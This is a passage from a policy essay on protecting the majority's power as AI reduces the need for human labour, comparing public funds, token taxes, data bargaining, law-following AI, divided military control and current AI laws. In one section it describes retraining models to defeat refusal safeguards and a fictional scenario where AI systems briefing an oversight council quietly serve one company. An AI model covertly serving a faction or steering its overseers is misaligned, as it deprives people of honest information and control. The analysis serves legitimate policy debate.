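Tennessee came closest when its Senate narrowly passed a bill in April 2025. According to WFAE's *Republicans say they will still push education based on legal status* (2025), the House sponsor withdrew the bill after a state review found that it could put more than $1 billion of federal school funding at risk. Activists credited the withdrawal to protests by hundreds of children at the Capitol, but the risk of losing federal money probably mattered more. That kind of outside pressure had disappeared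 from Louisiana.

Legislators also have their own financial reason to leave the right in place. Najarro cites an estimate by FWD.us, a group that campaigns to protect the ruling, that the ruling's beneficiaries pay over $633 billion more in lifetime taxes than their schooling costs. Even if that estimate is too high, educated children become taxpayers. This reason would disappear in an economy that did not need workers.

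In Germany, asylum seekers gained a protection that depended less on their usefulness. The government had kept payments to them low to avoid attracting more asylum seekers, and had restricted their right to work. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) ruled the payments "evidently insufficient" because they had not changed since 1993. According to a summary by the International Commission of Jurists, the court derived a right to a minimum standard of living from human dignity and held that migration policy could not justify going below it. The government obeyed, though asylum seekers could have done almost nothing to it if it had refused.

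The German government obeyed the court because voters, officials and politicians expect governments to do so, and would have punished one that did not. Both cases fit the answer given to Barnett's point about property, which was that courts can protect the weak as long as stronger people want the same protection. Neither shows what would happen if nearly everyone were weak. They also show how slowly law can work, since asylum seekers had lived on the same payments for nineteen years.

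### Six proposals

Most proposals for protecting the majority replace one source of its leverage with something else. The last column of the table assumes that the ruling group wants to escape the arrangement.

| Proposal | What it would replace | How a ruling group could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies, or a public fund | Wages | Cut the payments, or move profits to a company the fund does not own |
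| Token taxes | Taxes on work | Repeal them, or run models out of the tax office's sight |
| Collective bargaining over data | The power to withhold work | Train on data it already has, or on data that AI produces |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Soldiers and officials who refuse | Retrain the AI, or change the law |
| Divided control of military AI | Rival forces that can block a ruler | Put loyalists in charge of every body |
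| Wide access to capable AI | The ability to organise and resist | Keep better systems for itself, or cut off computing power |

### Money without work

Alaska has the longest record of paying residents from a public fund. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The amendment also forbade spending the principal. An ordinary law later set the yearly dividend, which began at $1,000 a person in 1982.

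In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which fell from about $2,050 to $1,022. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto the next year because the constitution protected the fund but not the payments. Mike Dunleavy then won the governorship promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature would not pay for it. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, but it bought less than a third as much.

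The legislature spent much of the difference on public services. Still, politicians cut the payment as soon as they wanted the money for something else, even though every adult who lost money could vote. The principal, which they could spend only if voters amended the constitution, survived. The designers of an AI fund could put the payments in the constitution too. That would make the payments harder to cut through ordinary politics, but a ruling group that could ignore the constitution could take both the payments and the fund itself.

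Norway's much larger fund also depends on voters being able to remove a government. Shares that people own individually might be somewhat safer, since they would come with votes on who runs the company. But the company could still issue its founders enough new shares to make everyone else's votes count for little.

Taxes face a different difficulty, because governments now raise so much from work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

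(1 − *a*) / [1 + *e*(1 − *a*)]

where *a* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and *e* measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. With *e* at 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the limit is 46% of GDP when capital takes 40% of income. It drops below 10% when capital takes 90%.

Irwin and colleagues propose filling the gap with a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies already bill by the token. The tax would add a percentage, such as 10%, to the price. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too. To stop companies from under-reporting, the cloud provider that runs the model would first check the token count from outside. If that failed, it would charge a rate based on average use for that kind of model. As a last resort,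 auditors would inspect the system.

They want governments to pass such a tax "preemptively", while governments still have some incentive to do so, but a later government could still repeal it. Another weakness is that the tax exempts AI that businesses sell to one another and covers only final use. In the economy that Saint-Paul's model leaves open, where owners sell robots and chips among themselves, very little use would be final. If the public's spending money came from a basic income, the government would also be collecting back a tenth of its own payments. A token tax could keep schools open during a long transition, but it would not give the government a new reason to need its people.

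### Bargaining with data

AI companies still need things that people write, record and discover. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their data and appoint trusted intermediaries to negotiate over it. An intermediary could ask for money, reports on how a company uses the data, or limits on what the resulting AI may do.

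Vincent and colleagues argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition drives its price towards zero. A single newspaper that withholds its archive does a model little harm, since the same facts appear elsewhere. If most newspapers withheld theirs, AI companies would have to pay. An agreement to do this might break competition law, so they ask regulators to exempt it explicitly. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have the political influence to weaken it. They also doubt that open models would be enough, because profiting from them takes capital.

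Unlike a fund or a tax, data bargaining gives people something they can refuse to hand over. But it is a form of labour leverage, and would probably fade at about the same time as other forms. A company keeps what its systems have learned from books it has already used, and it needs new data only while people know or do things that those systems cannot find out by experiment. Data bargaining is therefore most useful as a way to win something more lasting, such as voting shares or a board seat, while companies still want what people produce.

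### Machines that refuse

AI that refused unlawful orders would serve the same purpose as an officer who stalls or a clerk who loses the list. Unlike the proposals so far, it would keep working without anybody having to threaten the ruler. 80,000 Hours also suggests checking that the written rules companies train their models to follow would keep the models from helping with a seizure of power, and auditing models for secret loyalties.

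The obvious way round this protection is to retrain the model. A plotter who wants to corrupt an army has to win over thousands of people, any of whom may talk, but he can corrupt a million copies of one model by changing a single set of weights. Strict security inside laboratories, which 80,000 Hours also recommends, would make this harder for an employee or a thief, but would do less to hinder a chief executive who can authorise the change.

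Law-following AI is good protection against a coup, which breaks the law at a definite moment, but Louisiana suggests that it protects much less well against rulers who change the law first. A law-following AI in charge of voter registration there in 1900 would have demanded the poll-tax receipts and enforced the literacy test, and the courts would have backed it. It might have marked the test more fairly than the registrars did, which would have helped some people, but it would still have turned away tenant farmers who could not read or pay. Human officials, by contrast, have sometimes refused to apply a law they knew was wicked.

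Dividing control among several bodies is meant to make both kinds of cheating harder. A legislature, a court and the military command might each have to approve any change to a military system's training, or any use of it inside the country. Suppose a ruler has an independent 30% chance of capturing each body. His chance of capturing all three is then 2.7%. But if one party appoints the members of all three, capturing the party may be enough, and the chance is back near 30%.

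The bodies would also need independent technology. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a nine-member council of officials and executives oversees all American AI, but one company supplies every system that briefs its members. Those systems quietly serve the company's interests, so the company controls what the members know when they vote.

It also matters which powers the bodies divide. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, but the president alone may order them to. The rule prevents a rogue officer from starting a war but doesn't restrain a rogue president. A similar rule for automated forces could easily protect the commander from his subordinates while leaving everyone else unprotected from him.

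### Wider access and its dangers

Wide access to capable AI depends less on the ruling group's later good behaviour than the other remedies do, at least where people already hold copies of the models. How well it protects people depends on the gap between the AI they can run and the AI the ruling group can run. 80,000 Hours proposes narrowing that gap partly by building data centres in democracies outside the United States. A government with data centres on its own soil can keep them running even if a foreign company or president wants them shut down, so it has practical as well as legal control over them.

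Sharing AI capabilities widely could lead to serious misuse, and OpenAI already restricts Astra's cyber capabilities for this reason. Some people accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

This seems the most sensible compromise, but it gives up much of what made wide access attractive. The public would depend on Congress to use the capability for them instead of holding it directly. As AI improved, more capabilities would probably count as dangerous, so the share that people held directly could keep shrinking.

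### What is in force at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

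Outside auditors could in principle notice that a company had trained a model to favour its chief executive. But the commitments reported so far concern how companies control their systems, and none limits how much power a company or a president may gain from those systems. Trump also said he would choose the person who oversees the accord, and in October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The overseer would be working for the White House even if the danger came from there.

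Laws bind developers more firmly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of such risks.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, if the AI helps somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight. It would mostly exclude the kind of harm discussed here, such as an attack that an executive orders and supervises from start to finish, because the law focuses on AI that people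 fail to control.

Even so, officials would learn something about a company's private lead from the reports on internal models. The act also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which would widen access a little if the state paid for it. New York's RAISE Act, a similar safety law, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in some ways. It bans scoring people by their social behaviour and scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and it restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. These rules protect people's ability to organise against a government, whether or not that was their purpose. The Act also requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which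 requires them to examine weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code mentions concentration of power only among further examples that they may consider.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrict a ruler who wanted obedient AI soldiers. Its other protections can be delayed by ordinary legislation. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, although these duties had been law for two years.

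None of these measures, then, is aimed mainly at concentrated power, and stronger ones could easily make it worse. 80,000 Hours warns that tighter government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. An agency that could inspect every model, block any release and read every training plan would be an excellent safeguard under a government that leaves office when it loses an election, but it would also be the first thing a would-be dictator wanted to control. Having a legislature or a court inspect as well, and publishing the findings, would reduce this danger but make oversight slower and less secret.

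### Whether it is too early to bargain

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political economist Andy Hall (2026) doubts that anyone can settle these terms yet. OpenAI has proposed a national wealth fund, a 32-hour week at full pay and a tax on automated work, and Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds and taxes on computing power. Hall compares such plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. Americans won the New Deal, he argues, because strikers and populist movements threatened something more radical. People have not organised in the same way around AI, so nobody would defend the bargain if a company or government dropped it.

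Hall has good evidence that the coalition does not exist. AI had not reached the top 20 issues for American voters by January 2026, and in an April poll no more than 1% named it the most important. Bills in state legislatures dealt mostly with narrow matters such as employers' use of AI to monitor staff. He guesses that a real backlash would begin if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed AI, though he calls the number arbitrary. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly.

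Hall wants companies to publish better data on job losses and to accept commitments that start automatically, such as sharing profits once measured unemployment passes a set level. Companies would then pay only if the losses happened. This does not solve the commitment problem, because the promise would fall due just as workers were losing the means to enforce it. The company could also dispute whether AI had caused the losses. A trigger would be more credible if the company gave shares in advance to an independent trustee, who would release them when unemployment reached the threshold, because the company would then have to break the law to keep its money instead of merely failing to pay.

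If Hall is right that people organise only after they have been hurt, the majority's best chance lies between the first large job losses and the point where its labour and votes stop mattering. That interval could last decades, but Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, give a reason to fear it would be short. Inequality gives the rich more influence over government, which then does less to reduce inequality, and a sudden loss of jobs could speed up this cycle. They recommend strengthening unions, limiting money in politics and giving citizens direct control of part of public budgets. These reforms would be useful even if the jobs never disappear, so a coalition for them could form before people agree about AI.

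Organising such a coalition means talking openly about how a few people could take power, and 80,000 Hours worries that this could give ambitious people ideas. It prefers work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, to detailed accounts of how a coup would work. This caution is reasonable for technical details, but it is a weak reason to stay silent about the danger in general. People in a position to seize a government can probably work out that obedient soldiers would help, and the public cannot guard against a danger it has never heard of.

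A scramble for control is the more convincing fear. Someone who believes a rival is about to take control has a motive to take it first, and this has already influenced the industry. In a 2017 email that Hall quotes, two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Elon Musk that, like him, they worried Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". They therefore objected to a structure for OpenAI that would have let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk left the board the following year and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.
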